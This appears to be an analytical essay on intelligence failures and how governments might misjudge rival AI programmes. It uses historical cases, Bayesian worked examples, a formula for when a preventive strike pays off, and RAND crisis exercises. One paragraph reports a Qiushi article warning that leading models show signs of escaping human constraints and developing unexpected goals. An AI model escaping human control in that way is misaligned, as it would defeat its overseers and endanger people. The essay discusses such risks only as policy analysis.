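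Vaynman and Volpe describe a "dead zone" for arms control, where a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and the technology is widely integrated into the armed forces and the economy. Inspecting a nuclear power station reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft, but an inspector checking what an AI model is for might need to see its code, training data and users. A rival could use that information to copy the model or attack the systems that depend on it. A government might refuse such an inspection even if it had nothing to hide, so a refusal is poor evidence of guilt.

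AI also makes it faster to turn civilian products into weapons. Vaynman and Volpe imagine a self-steering cargo ship fitted with missile launchers, which would still look like any other cargo ship. They think retraining a model for military work could take hours, whereas older conversions took months. The Soviet Union had to build a civilian organisation, Biopreparat, to hide its biological weapons programme, but an AI company already has a real civilian business and could use the same computers for military work.

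Governments can make military technology easier to recognise. In the 1960s, American and Soviet space rockets and long-range missiles were deployed in much the same way. By the 1970s, both countries had put their missiles in underground silos at remote sites, while space rockets still stood above ground, so observers could tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe want the leading AI states and companies to form a "cartel" that would deliberately create similar differences between military and civilian AI, for example by running military AI on separate networks and special hardware, or by giving it a digital watermark that inspectors could check.

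They accept that members would be tempted to cheat, and argue that the cartel could work only if a secret advantage would be small and short-lived. But strategists who fear superintelligence expect that whoever develops it first could gain a large and permanent advantage. Because the cartel's rules would apply to military systems, a commercial laboratory could also develop superintelligence on ordinary civilian hardware without breaking them.

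## Why governments misjudge rivals: what the cases share and where they differ

Governments made mistakes in both directions, and they had very different amounts of time and evidence:

| Case | Direction of error | Main evidence at the time | Time to decide | What corrected the error | What governments did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German bomb | False positive | Early German research, the Americans' own progress | Years | A spy, then captured laboratories and papers | Sped up the Manhattan Project |
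| Soviet bomb | False negative about timing | Ore surveys, shipping papers | Years | Radioactive dust from the first test | Spent more on weapons afterwards |
| Soviet biological weapons | False negative about scale | Suspicious military sites, an anthrax outbreak | Years | A defector, then visits | Made accusations, then confronted Moscow |
| Missile gap | False positive | Test flights, factory floor space, a few aerial photographs | Years | Satellite photographs | Built more missiles |
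| Nuclear alarms, 1979 to 1995 | False alarms | One display or one kind of sensor | Minutes | Other sensors and officers' judgement | Raised readiness at most |
| Iraq before 1991 | False negative | No sign of a coordinated nuclear programme | Months | Inspections after the Gulf War | Dismantled the programme |
| Iraq, 2002 to 2003 | False positive | Past weapons, aluminium tubes, Curveball | Months | A search after the invasion | Invaded |
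| Iran, 2025 to 2026 | Disputed | Measured uranium, signs of weapons research | Days to years, depending on the estimate | Nothing conclusive yet | Attacked twice |
| DeepSeek | False negative, then an overreaction | Published models and papers | Months | The success of R1, then independent tests | Argued over export controls |

Outside the Second World War, governments launched preventive attacks only on Iraq and Iran, which could retaliate with far less force than the Soviet Union could. Two countries are too few to establish a general pattern.

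Most of the errors ended when a new kind of evidence arrived, such as a satellite photograph or a defector's testimony. Analysts rarely corrected themselves by rethinking the evidence they already had. The decisive evidence about Germany, the missile gap and Iraq came only after the Manhattan Project, the missile build-up and the invasion had begun.

### Errors of judgement

People tend to interpret new evidence to fit what they already believe, a central theme of Robert Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). Jervis thought the habit partly reasonable, because nobody can make sense of scattered reports without some theory to organise them. Analysts go wrong when they count a report as support for one theory even though it fits the alternatives equally well. CIA analysts did this when they treated the high price of Iraq's aluminium tubes as a sign that the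 tubes were meant for nuclear use.

People could make the same mistake with DeepSeek's admission that its V4 model trailed American models. Someone convinced that China hides its strength could see the admission as deception, while someone who thinks China is behind could see it as honest, and both would think the evidence had confirmed their view.

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, collected much of the experimental evidence in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). In one experiment, people watched a blurred picture slowly come into focus. Those who started with a blurrier version needed a sharper picture before they recognised it, apparently because they held on to wrong early guesses. An agency's longest-serving expert on a rival may hold on to early mistakes in the same way.

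Heuer also warned analysts against mirror-imaging, the assumption that foreigners think as they do. Arthur Compton made this mistake in his 1942 forecast of a German bomb. The American belief that China is racing to AGI may be another example. Transformer argues that Americans have projected their own hopes and fears onto China. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI plan, is about spreading AI through the economy and never mentions AGI or superintelligence. Beijing has also made no concerted move to centralise the country's computing power, as it would need to do for the kind of state-led AGI project Silicon Valley imagines. Some prominent Chinese scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, think true AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world. An intelligence agency that looked only for giant data centres could miss an AGI project based on that view.

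An analyst can also overcorrect for mirror-imaging. The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, have said they want to build AGI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a survey of recent Chinese statements, reports that the Beijing developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. An American agency would have to judge the companies' aims separately from the government's.

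**Anchoring** means staying too close to a starting figure. Heuer describes an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who showed people a random number and then asked what percentage of UN members were African countries. People shown 10 typically guessed 25%, and those shown 65 typically guessed 45%. The CIA's forecast of a Soviet bomb in 1953 seems to have anchored analysts too, since they kept repeating it even after the Soviet test. With AI, the anchor could be an old estimate of the American lead, such as the belief, common until R1, that China was years behind.

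Agencies also overcorrect for their last failure. They were surprised in 1991 to learn that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme, and that surprise helped to produce the false positive of 2002. Overcorrection was hard to tell from learning at the time, because Iraq really had hidden a programme before. DeepSeek could have a similar effect, by making analysts who missed one cheap Chinese model too ready to see a breakthrough in the next. The Washington Times (2025) reported that DeepSeek's success had surprised OpenAI, and that the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, admitted that American intelligence had not watched technological and economic targets well enough.

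### Secrecy that separates experts from evidence

Governments also keep secrets from their own experts. During the missile gap, for example, RAND's analysts saw only the Air Force's figures.

Secrecy could divide knowledge about AI in a similar way. A government analyst might be able to read documents stolen from a Chinese laboratory but have no experience of training a large model. Researchers at Anthropic or OpenAI have that experience, but most would not be allowed to see the documents. The companies also keep their own secrets, such as the evidence Anthropic removed from METR's public report.

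The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes a bill that would bring the two groups closer together. The National Security Agency would run a three-year trial of sharing intelligence and threat information with leading AI developers, and intelligence staff could spend time working at technology companies. Both measures would also bring the agencies closer to firms that have a financial interest in how Washington sees China.

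### Who gains from the threat

During the missile gap debate, each armed service favoured the estimate that suited its budget. Many American AI companies likewise gain if Washington believes it is in a close race with China.

Some of their claims have gone directly to intelligence officials. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars of government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites. Transformer traces the same argument through a decade of lobbying:

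- In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.
- In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI".
- In 2025 OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on the government's AI plan, and used it to support every proposal, including weaker copyright limits on training data.

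OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised over $100 million for candidates who support the AI industry. According to a Wired investigation retold in People's Daily's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026), a group linked to the fund offered social media influencers about $5,000 a video to promote American AI and warn about China's. Some influencers did not say who was paying them.

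This is good evidence that companies use the threat, but it does not show that the threat is false. The Army and Navy also had budgets to protect in 1960, yet their low missile estimates were the closest to the truth. Transformer accepts that some of the people who warn about China are sincere. The companies also disagree about chip sales to China. Anthropic wants tighter controls, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls the controls misguided. Anthropic's position may help it against Chinese competitors, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for laws that would slow his own company down. That would be odd if the warnings were only a way to avoid regulation.

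Some analysts who do not sell AI share some of the same worries. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, found Chinese and other open models only months behind in hacking skills. Oscar Delaney and many academics take the danger of a race to superintelligence seriously. But the field is small, and analysts are independent to varying degrees. The foundation now called Coefficient Giving has funded the RAND Corporation and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose staff helped shape American policy on chips. It once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. The magazine Transformer discloses that the foundation is also its main funder, so the critics of the race story share a backer with some of the people they criticise.

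The independent evidence is strongest on how good Chinese models are and much weaker on whether the Chinese government is racing to superintelligence, which is the claim that could justify a strike.

### Why AI is harder to judge from inside government

In the dispute over Iraq's aluminum tubes, the US government had its own centrifuge experts, who had no commercial interest in the answer, although the CIA overruled them. Most people who have trained a leading AI model work for a company that sells one, so officials who want to know whether a Chinese result is a real advance will often have to ask a competitor of the laboratory that produced it.

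The CIA is becoming more dependent on such companies. In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, Ratcliffe (2026) said that the agency had opened an office to deal with private firms and had made nearly 400 technology purchases in six months. He also said that it would be fair to compare the abilities of the most advanced models to "digital nuclear weapons". The people who supply the agency's tools may also be best placed to advise it on the threat, though buying a company's software does not oblige the CIA to accept that company's view of China.

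Experts also disagree about what drives AI progress, whereas the CIA and the Energy Department agreed on what a centrifuge had to do. Jake Sullivan looks mainly at chips, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan stresses better methods, and Yao would look for robots. Some American officials doubt that AGI is near, and Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, has called the idea "effectively proven wrong". Two analysts could therefore agree on every fact about a Chinese laboratory and still disagree about how dangerous it was.

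### What American agencies say about spying on Chinese AI

American officials have become unusually open about wanting more intelligence on Chinese technology. Deputy CIA director Ellis said the agency's top priority was China, and in particular helping American companies keep "a decisive technological advantage" in areas such as AI and chips (Axios, *Tech race with China is top intel priority, deputy CIA director says*, 2025). Defense One (2026) reported that by April 2026 the CIA had doubled its foreign intelligence reports on technology, partly to follow how China uses advanced AI.

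Ellis went further at a conference in Washington on 8 September 2026. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, he said the CIA needed different targets because much of the relevant information was in private hands. *CIA seeks to use all aspects of spying against China* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported him as saying that information held by Chinese companies working on AI, semiconductors and biotechnology could count as intelligence. Beijing's reply included the word "bandit" (CNA's *China slams 'bandit' CIA after economic espionage remarks* (2026)).

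These statements show that American agencies want to collect intelligence on Chinese AI companies, but not how well they are doing it. China's security ministry says it has dealt the CIA's networks in the country a "fatal blow", according to Global Times, but outsiders cannot check that claim either.

More reports do not guarantee better judgement. Heuer describes a study in which experienced horse-racing handicappers predicted results using 5, 10, 20 and then 40 pieces of information about each horse. Their accuracy stayed about the same while their confidence rose. The extra attention could also put analysts under the kind of indirect pressure that Paul Pillar described analysts facing before the Iraq war.

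### How Beijing sees American AI

Chinese writers disagree about how well their country is doing in AI. In June 2026 the Communist Party journal *Hongqi Wengao* published an essay by Yang Jianlei, who wrote that foreigners still controlled the supply of the best training chips and that Western researchers had produced most of the central ideas behind modern AI. He wrote that China was good at improving on other people's methods, but was left in the awkward position of a "chaser" each time the technology changed. Yang also listed Chinese strengths, including plentiful electricity and the world's most complete range of industries, and thought foreign pressure might push China to find a better route.

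Zhou Li was more confident in a September 2026 essay for a Beijing reading club. He wrote that the gap with the best American models kept narrowing, and cited tests in which Chinese models had come first. He also wrote that the American government treated AI as a tool of national security but could not agree on who should control it. According to foreign reports he cited, it had used generative AI to choose targets in Iran, while the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". Jervis found in 1976 that governments tend to see rivals as more united and deliberate than they are, a mistake Zhou's essay avoids.

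Other Chinese analysts may underestimate American AI. According to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), the scholar Jiang Yuhao argued that huge American spending had brought few productivity gains outside the technology industry, and that current models could handle only explicit, repetitive work. The claim about productivity may well be right, but the claim about models is hard to reconcile with an OpenAI model disproving a major conjecture in topology two months later. A government that believed models were so limited could be slow to notice an American breakthrough.

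On 16 November 2026, an article in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's main theoretical journal, warned that leading AI models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. It said that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that humans did not expect, and could even threaten human survival. The journal's website repeated the warning on 27 November. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet.

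The article may not signal a change of policy. The Chinese phrase can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, and some readers may take the article as the journal's own view. The article recommends that countries keep AI under human control and begin by cooperating on less sensitive subjects such as disaster relief, but it does not call for slowing down.

Hendrycks and colleagues think a state could resort to sabotage because it fears either a loss of control that endangers everyone or an American monopoly on superintelligence. *Qiushi* describes the first danger but doesn't mention the second, and instead criticizes export controls and countries that treat everything about AI as a security matter. This is some evidence that Beijing has begun to take extreme risks seriously, but it is not evidence that Chinese leaders expect the United States to gain permanent dominance, as Delaney's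 forecast assumes they do.

Chinese state media regularly accuse the United States of inflating the threat from China. People's Daily links the influencer campaign to official American documents, including a 2026 intelligence assessment that called China the "most capable" competitor in AI and a Commerce Department evaluation that called Chinese models "adversary AI". It argues that such alarm helps American companies escape regulation and helps the government justify export controls. Global Times similarly accuses the CIA of exaggerating, and suggests the agency will always have work if every successful Chinese industry counts as a threat.

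Both newspapers speak for a government that wants fewer export controls, so they have a stake in the argument too. Still, American critics make much of the same case, and the influencer story came from an American magazine. If Chinese officials accept the charge that American alarm is only salesmanship, they may wrongly dismiss a sincere warning that a particular project has gone too far.

Terminology can mislead both sides. The usual Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and suggests broad usefulness more than a machine that matches humans. An American who searched Chinese documents for the term could mistake a plan for software used in many industries for an AGI programme. In September 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". A Chinese analyst who counted mentions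 of superintelligence in American documents would now see a large increase, even though the technology had not changed.

### Where the analogies fail

Counting launchers in satellite photographs could settle the dispute over the missile gap because everyone agreed on what a missile launcher was. No similar count could settle how close a laboratory is to superintelligence, so two rival governments could exchange all their data and still disagree about what it meant.

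Inspectors could enter Iraq with a mandate from the UN Security Council and a list of places to visit, and their task was to determine whether certain objects existed. No treaty gives anyone a similar right to enter an AI laboratory, where the main question would be how fast the research was going. METR could not measure that precisely even when working inside Anthropic with the company's help.

The nuclear alarms tested sensors and the officers who read them. They lasted only minutes, too short a time for budgets, rivalries between agencies or an official's wish for a particular answer to affect the result. A false judgement about an AI project would probably form over months, in meetings and drafts, as the one about Iraq did. The calm of NORAD's officers is therefore weak evidence that governments would avoid such a mistake.

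In other ways, judging a rival's AI should be easier. Chinese companies publish papers and let anyone download many of their best models, so analysts can test those models and correct mistakes about them within weeks. Analysts had no comparable access to Soviet weapons designs or Iraqi warheads.

The cases are also a biased sample, because historians write more about intelligence failures and near-disasters than about correct estimates. They show how governments go wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens. A strategist who took them as typical would conclude that intelligence agencies are nearly always wrong, which nobody has shown.

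Finally, by 1945 the world knew that an atomic bomb was possible and roughly what it did. Nobody has built a superintelligence, and experts still argue about what one could do. The fear of a German bomb in 1942 is the closest parallel, because nobody had built an atomic bomb then either.

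## How much confidence a strike would need

A government deciding whether to attack a rival's AI project would almost never be certain what the rival was building, so it would have to act on a probability. The historical cases cannot provide that probability, but a worked example with illustrative numbers can show how much a warning should change the government's estimate and when attacking would make sense.

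### What a warning is worth

Suppose there is a 2% chance that a rival is near a capability jump. An intelligence agency has a method that gives a warning in 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 10% of harmless projects. If the method gives a warning, the chance that the rival is near a jump rises to 15.5%, though it could easily be mistaken for about 90%.

Imagine 1,000 situations like this one. In 20 of them the rival really is near a jump, and the method catches 18. In the other 980 it is not, but the method flags 98 of them anyway. That makes 116 warnings, of which 18 are correct:

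18 / (18 + 98) = 15.5%.

Most of the warnings are false because harmless projects are so much more common than dangerous ones. Ignoring this is called base-rate neglect.

A second warning from an independent method of the same quality would raise the chance to 62%. About 16 of the 18 real cases would also set off the second method, compared with about 10 of the 98 harmless ones. If the second method gave an all-clear instead, the chance would fall back to 2%, because with these error rates one all-clear exactly cancels one warning.

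The starting probability matters as much as the warnings:

| Chance before any warning | After one warning | After two independent warnings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4% | 29% |
| 2% | 15.5% | 62% |
| 10% | 50% | 90% |

Two agencies could therefore agree about the quality of a warning and still reach very different conclusions. Nobody has a good way to choose between the rows, since no state has ever reached superintelligence. In *War and Chance*, Friedman (2019) says the central difficulty of judging uncertainty in international politics is that the judgements that matter most also tend to be the most subjective.

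The error rates are uncertain too. An agency could estimate how often its method flags harmless projects by trying it on ordinary commercial laboratories, but it would need real jumps to test how often the method catches them. Small differences in these rates matter. If the method wrongly flagged 20% of harmless projects instead of 10%, one warning would raise the chance only to about 8%.

Repeated checking creates another problem. If an agency reviews a harmless project ten times, and each review independently has a 10% chance of a false warning, the chance of at least one false warning is

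1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%.

The same is true if it reviews ten harmless laboratories once each. A leader who saw all ten reviews of one project, with one warning and nine all-clears, should conclude that the project was almost certainly harmless, but a leader who saw only the warning would put the chance of danger at 15.5%. Officials are more likely to pass an alarming report upwards than a reassuring one, so leaders may often see only the warning without knowing it.

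### The threshold for striking

Whether 15.5% is enough to justify an attack depends on what the government stands to lose. Let *p* be the chance that the project is real and *L* the loss if the rival succeeds. A strike has a chance *e* of stopping a real project, and it brings the government a loss of *C* whether or not the project is real.

If the government does nothing, its expected loss is *pL*. If it strikes, it pays *C* and may still suffer the loss, because the project may be real and the strike may fail. Its expected loss is then

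*C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L*.

Striking is better when this is less than *pL*, which happens when *p* is greater than

*p\** = *C* / (*eL*).

Suppose that a strike would do the government 1 unit of harm, the rival's success would do it 20, and a strike has a 50% chance of working. The threshold for striking is then 1 / (0.5 × 20), or a 10% chance that the rival would otherwise succeed. After one warning, that chance is 15.5%, so the government should attack, even though the attack is about 85% likely to be a mistake.

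If the government followed this rule in all 1,000 situations, it would launch 116 strikes. Of these, 98 would hit harmless projects and 18 would hit real ones, but only nine of the 18 would work. The policy is still worthwhile under the formula, because avoiding nine losses of 20 saves 180, while the 116 strikes cost 1 each. But *C* covers only the attacker's costs, so the formula leaves out harm to the people hit by the 98 mistaken strikes, except where that harm also hurts the attacker.

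If the strike has only a 25% chance of working, the threshold doubles to 20% and one warning is no longer enough. Other combinations, with *C* still at 1, give very different thresholds:

| Chance that the strike works | Loss of 10 | Loss of 20 | Loss of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 40% | 20% | 4% |
| 50% | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| 90% | 11% | 6% | 1% |

A government therefore needs good intelligence about its own weapons and their targets as well as about the rival's progress. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a rival's AI programme could be eliminated at all. An attack could destroy a data centre but leave copies of the model elsewhere and researchers who know how to train another. If a strike would only delay the rival, *e* should be lower still, unless the attacker has a plan for using the extra time.

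### Retaliation, waiting and other complications

In the example, a strike harms the government that launches it only a twentieth as much as the rival's success would. That might be reasonable for deniable sabotage, but it is hard to believe of a missile attack on a nuclear power. Suppose the strike itself does 1 unit of harm to the government, and there is a 5% chance that the rival retaliates and does 100 more. The expected harm from striking rises from 1 to 6, which raises the threshold from 10% to 60%, so two independent warnings would only just be enough. At a 10% chance of retaliation, the threshold rises above 100%, and the government should not attack even if it is certain that the project is real. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless.

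A mistaken strike may also do more harm than a justified one. It could persuade a rival that had no dangerous project to start one, and allies would be less likely to forgive it. If a strike on a harmless project does 3 units of harm and a strike on a dangerous one still does 1, the confidence needed to justify a strike rises from 10% to 25%.

The formula also compares attacking now with never attacking, but a government can usually wait and check again. In the original example, striking after one warning gives an expected loss of about 2.6. Waiting for a second, independent assessment and striking only if it confirms the warning reduces this to about 1.9. The second assessment prevents most mistaken strikes and still detects 90% of the real projects that the first detected.

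Waiting is risky because the rival may finish or the chance to sabotage its project may pass, but the risk has to be high before a quick strike makes sense. On these numbers, waiting for the second opinion is better unless a real project has about a 50% chance of finishing before the opinion arrives, or the delay would cut the strike's chance of working from 50% to below about 28%. Procedures that allow a few weeks for checking could therefore prevent many mistaken strikes at little risk.

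A second warning raises the probability this much only if it is independent of the first. Suppose that half the time the second method draws on the same information as the first, and so always agrees with it in those cases. Two warnings would then mean a 24% chance of a real project, not 62%. If the two methods always shared their information, the second warning would add nothing. Nearly all the reporting on Iraq's mobile weapons factories came from Curveball. Two reports about a Chinese laboratory might likewise both come from one rumour among its engineers or one satellite photograph.

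The loss, *L*, is the hardest number to choose. If superintelligence would let a rival dominate the world permanently, a government might set *L* at 200 instead of 20. The threshold then falls to 1%, which is below the 2% chance that the project is real before any warning arrives, so the government should attack even without a warning. At 1,000, the threshold is 0.2%. Even an all-clear from the method leaves a 0.23% chance that the project is real, so the government should attack regardless of the intelligence.

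The formula is hard to trust when the stakes are extreme, because a frightened government can justify almost any attack by choosing a large enough loss, *L*, and an opponent can reject almost any attack by assigning equally enormous harm to nuclear war. Experts also disagree about *L*. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, accept that the belief in a decisive advantage gives states a motive for preventive war, but they question whether the winner of the race could dominate everyone else.

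The leading state can influence what its rival fears. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that the United States might prevent a war simply by making its adversaries more confident that it would not trample them. In the example, if reassurance halved the rival's expected loss to 10, the threshold would rise to 20% and one warning would no longer lead to an attack, even if the rival's estimate of American progress stayed the same.

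### How sensible governments can fight mistaken wars

A rival decides whether to build partly by guessing how its enemy will react. The example so far leaves this out, because it treats the rival's project as something that either exists or does not, like a disease. Political scientists have used game theory to study such decisions, mainly about nuclear weapons, with the 2003 Iraq war as the leading case.

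In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) model a rising state that could secretly arm itself and a declining state that could attack to prevent this. If the declining state can see everything, there is peace. The rising state does not try to arm, because it knows it would be attacked before it gained anything from doing so.

Secrecy removes this stable outcome. If the declining state never attacked, the rising state could safely build its weapon and present it as a fait accompli. But if the rising state always built, the declining state would attack, and if it never built, the declining state would have no reason to attack, which would make building safe again. Neither side can settle on a predictable policy, so the rising state sometimes builds and the declining state sometimes attacks without conclusive evidence. Some of those attacks hit a state that was not building anything, even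 though neither side in the model panics or misreads the evidence.

The better deterrence works, the fewer dangerous projects there will be, and the more likely any given warning is to be false. If fear of sabotage reduced the chance of a dangerous project from 2% to 0.5%, the chance that a single warning was correct would fall from 15.5% to 4%. A government that still attacked after a single warning would then be wrong about 96% of the time.

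A writer at Duck of Minerva replied to Debs and Monteiro that inspections make it harder for a state to build weapons in secret, which gives other states more reason to believe its promise not to build them.

*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe 2016) studies a rival whose programme takes time. An earlier version, a chapter in *Economic Origins of War and Peace* (Coe 2012), sets out the mathematics. The rival has to overcome two technical hurdles and could get past either at any time. The other state only occasionally learns which stage the programme has reached. The rival keeps trying unless the two sides make a deal.

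When the shift in power would be large enough to be worth a war, the observing state tolerates the programme at first and attacks if it sees that the rival has passed the first hurdle. It may also attack after a long silence, because its suspicion grows when no news arrives. If the rival has a 30% chance of passing the first hurdle in each period and then a 10% chance of passing the second, the observer should think it 28% likely that the rival is past the first hurdle after one period without news, 60% likely after three, and 94% likely after ten.

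Silence does not always have this effect. If the second hurdle is easier than the first, with a 50% chance of passing it in each period, the suspicion never rises above 43%. A rival that had passed the first hurdle would probably have finished by now, so its lack of a weapon is evidence that it has not passed the first hurdle. Analysts who disagreed about which part of building a superintelligence was hardest would therefore interpret the same silence differently.

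Chance plays a large part in what happens next. The rival may finish before anyone expects it, or a reassuring report may arrive in time to end a crisis. If no report comes, the observer may attack a programme that was still at an early stage. Coe's chapter calls such a war "mistaken", although the rival is trying to build a weapon and the observer is wrong only about the rival's progress. In Debs and Monteiro's model, the victim may have no programme at all.

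In Coe's simulations, better intelligence sharply reduces the chance of a mistaken war, because more of the observer's attacks follow a definite sighting. But it generally makes war more likely overall, because the observer catches more programmes at the advanced stage. If intelligence was very poor to begin with, a small improvement can make war less likely, because the observer waits longer in the hope of news and the rival has more time to finish. Good monitoring also makes it easier to enforce a deal under which the rival stops building, which avoids both war and a new weapon.

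Slowing a rival down can backfire in a similar way. In the simulations, an observer facing a less capable rival waits longer before attacking, and sometimes the extra time more than offsets the rival's slower progress. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* concludes that governments should judge each such measure by its likely effect on each rival.

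Some of the model's assumptions fit AI badly. In the model, everyone learns at once when the rival succeeds, as with a nuclear test, but a laboratory could keep a superintelligence secret. It has only one side building the weapon, which the observer already has. The model also leaves out limited strikes, the main tool of MAIM, and assumes that any news about the rival's stage is true. Coe notes that false reports would make mistaken wars more likely.

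*Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017) allows for a limited strike. In its model, a state with imperfect intelligence can launch a pinpoint attack on a suspected bomb or demand that its enemy open its facilities.

### Can a state know too much about its rival?

Debs and Monteiro find that perfect visibility brings peace, but in models of technology races, information can also be dangerous. In an early model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, teams racing to build a powerful AI can save time by neglecting safety. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) explain in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that knowing too much about a rival's progress makes a disaster more likely in this model, because it increases the pressure to neglect safety.

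Roussel and colleagues built a model in which two states choose whether to race to superintelligence or pause, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When the states are confident about what it takes to build superintelligence, the leader expects to win and the follower becomes desperate, so both are more inclined to race. Under moderate uncertainty, pausing makes sense in more situations because neither state can be sure that racing would succeed.

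These results do not contradict Debs and Monteiro, because the states are making different decisions. A state considering an attack needs information to tell a real project from a harmless one. A state deciding how carefully to develop its own AI may take less care if it learns that a rival is just behind. In an AI race, states would face both decisions at once, so the same intelligence report could prevent a mistaken strike and also lead a laboratory to skip safety tests.

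Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is more pessimistic. In Tan's model, a disaster caused by one side would ruin both, so waiting gives a state no protection from its rival's mistakes. The size of the disaster therefore doesn't affect the choice between going first and going second, although a more harmful error is usually a stronger reason to wait. Each side hurries for fear of losing. Tan finds that verifying each other's research would slow the race during development but make the final stage, when one side might break out, less stable.

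In Roussel and colleagues' model, by contrast, a frightening enough disaster persuades both states to pause. Tan attributes a similar disagreement with another study to timing, because states that have not begun to race can still choose restraint, while states already racing assume that the other will go ahead. Tan also assumes that the loser gets almost nothing, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question. States have more reason to wait if coming second is tolerable.

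### What people do in exercises

In practice, officials do not calculate *p\** before a meeting. The RAND Corporation has been running exercises called "Day After AGI" to see how people reason in an AI crisis. According to RAND's account of one scenario, participants play the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, and must recommend a response.

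*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. The scenario begins with American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American AI company announces that it has crossed a threshold it says amounts to AGI, and asks the government for direct support.

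The participants realised they had to judge whether the technical claims were true. China's 12-month timetable assumed that AGI was achievable in that time, and the American company had an obvious interest in being believed. The participants wanted the government to be able to assess such claims quickly, and to tell whether reaching AGI first would give a lasting advantage.

Their recommendations depended heavily on what they already believed about that advantage, which corresponds to *L* in the formula. Those who expected it to be large were more open to measures that might help American AI but destabilise relations with China. They also thought time was short and favoured an aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. Those more worried about AI escaping human control were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.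 People also disagreed about how much time was available, because they defined AGI differently.

This suggests that better intelligence about China would not have been enough to produce agreement. The people with the lowest threshold for drastic action were also the most willing to skip the procedures that might reveal a mistake, which seems dangerous.

RAND has since used the same format for other crises. It published a report on a scenario called Cyber Surprise in March 2026. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) cover another, Viral Uplift, in *Infinite Potential*, and after that exercise they proposed measures including more intelligence and counterintelligence work. Rich Girven, who works on the series, describes the exercises as a growing body of evidence about how people reason, agree and sometimes falter under deep uncertainty.

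An exercise is a good way to find questions that nobody in the room can answer, or words that everyone is using differently, but it cannot show how likely a real government would be to attack. Six runs are too few to estimate a frequency, and the players know that nobody will die if they are wrong. The designers also decide what the intelligence reports contain, whereas officials in a real crisis would argue over whether to believe them. The participants play only the American side, so they do not find out how Chinese leaders would have responded.

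Two Moonshots also did not test whether players would bomb a data centre. CNAS's proposed exercise on stopping a Chinese AGI project would come closer. It would be more informative if the organisers gave similar groups the same crisis with different evidence, such as one warning for some groups and two independent warnings for others. If both sets of groups were equally ready to strike, the strength of the evidence probably did not determine their decisions.

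## Analytic methods, decision rules and communication that could prevent a mistaken strike

After Iraq, American reformers tried to prevent another false positive mainly by changing how analysts work. In 2007 the director of national intelligence issued Intelligence Community Directive 203, which set standards for every US intelligence agency and was revised in 2015. Analysts must describe how reliable their sources are, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternative explanations and explain why a judgement has changed. Under these rules, the 2002 estimate would have had to state how much it depended on Curveball, and why the judgement that Iraq "could have" biological weapons had changed to "has".

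The 2015 version also gives each expression of likelihood a numerical range:

| Wording | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1 to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5 to 20% |
| Unlikely | 20 to 45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45 to 55% |
| Likely | 55 to 80% |
| Very likely | 80 to 95% |
| Almost certain | 95 to 99% |

Analysts state their confidence separately from likelihood, based on the quality of their evidence. If a single warning meant a 15.5% chance that a rival was near a capability jump, analysts would call the jump "very unlikely", which might surprise a leader who had heard only that the warning method catches 90% of real cases.

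There seems to be no public test of whether the directive has made American estimates more accurate. Alexandru Marcoci and colleagues (2019) instead tested whether reviewers can agree on how well a report meets the standards. Fifteen people marked 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. Individual marks were unreliable, but averages across several reviewers were much more reliable, and the researchers recommended at least three reviewers for each report.

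The standards apply only to analysts, not to the leaders who decide whether to strike. In June 2025 American intelligence agencies still saw no sign that Iran had decided to build a bomb, but President Trump ordered strikes on Iran anyway.

### Competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, the CIA veteran who collected research on analysts' errors, also devised a method called analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst lists the plausible explanations, marks whether each piece of evidence fits or conflicts with each one, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. The method is meant to stop analysts from only collecting support for their first idea.

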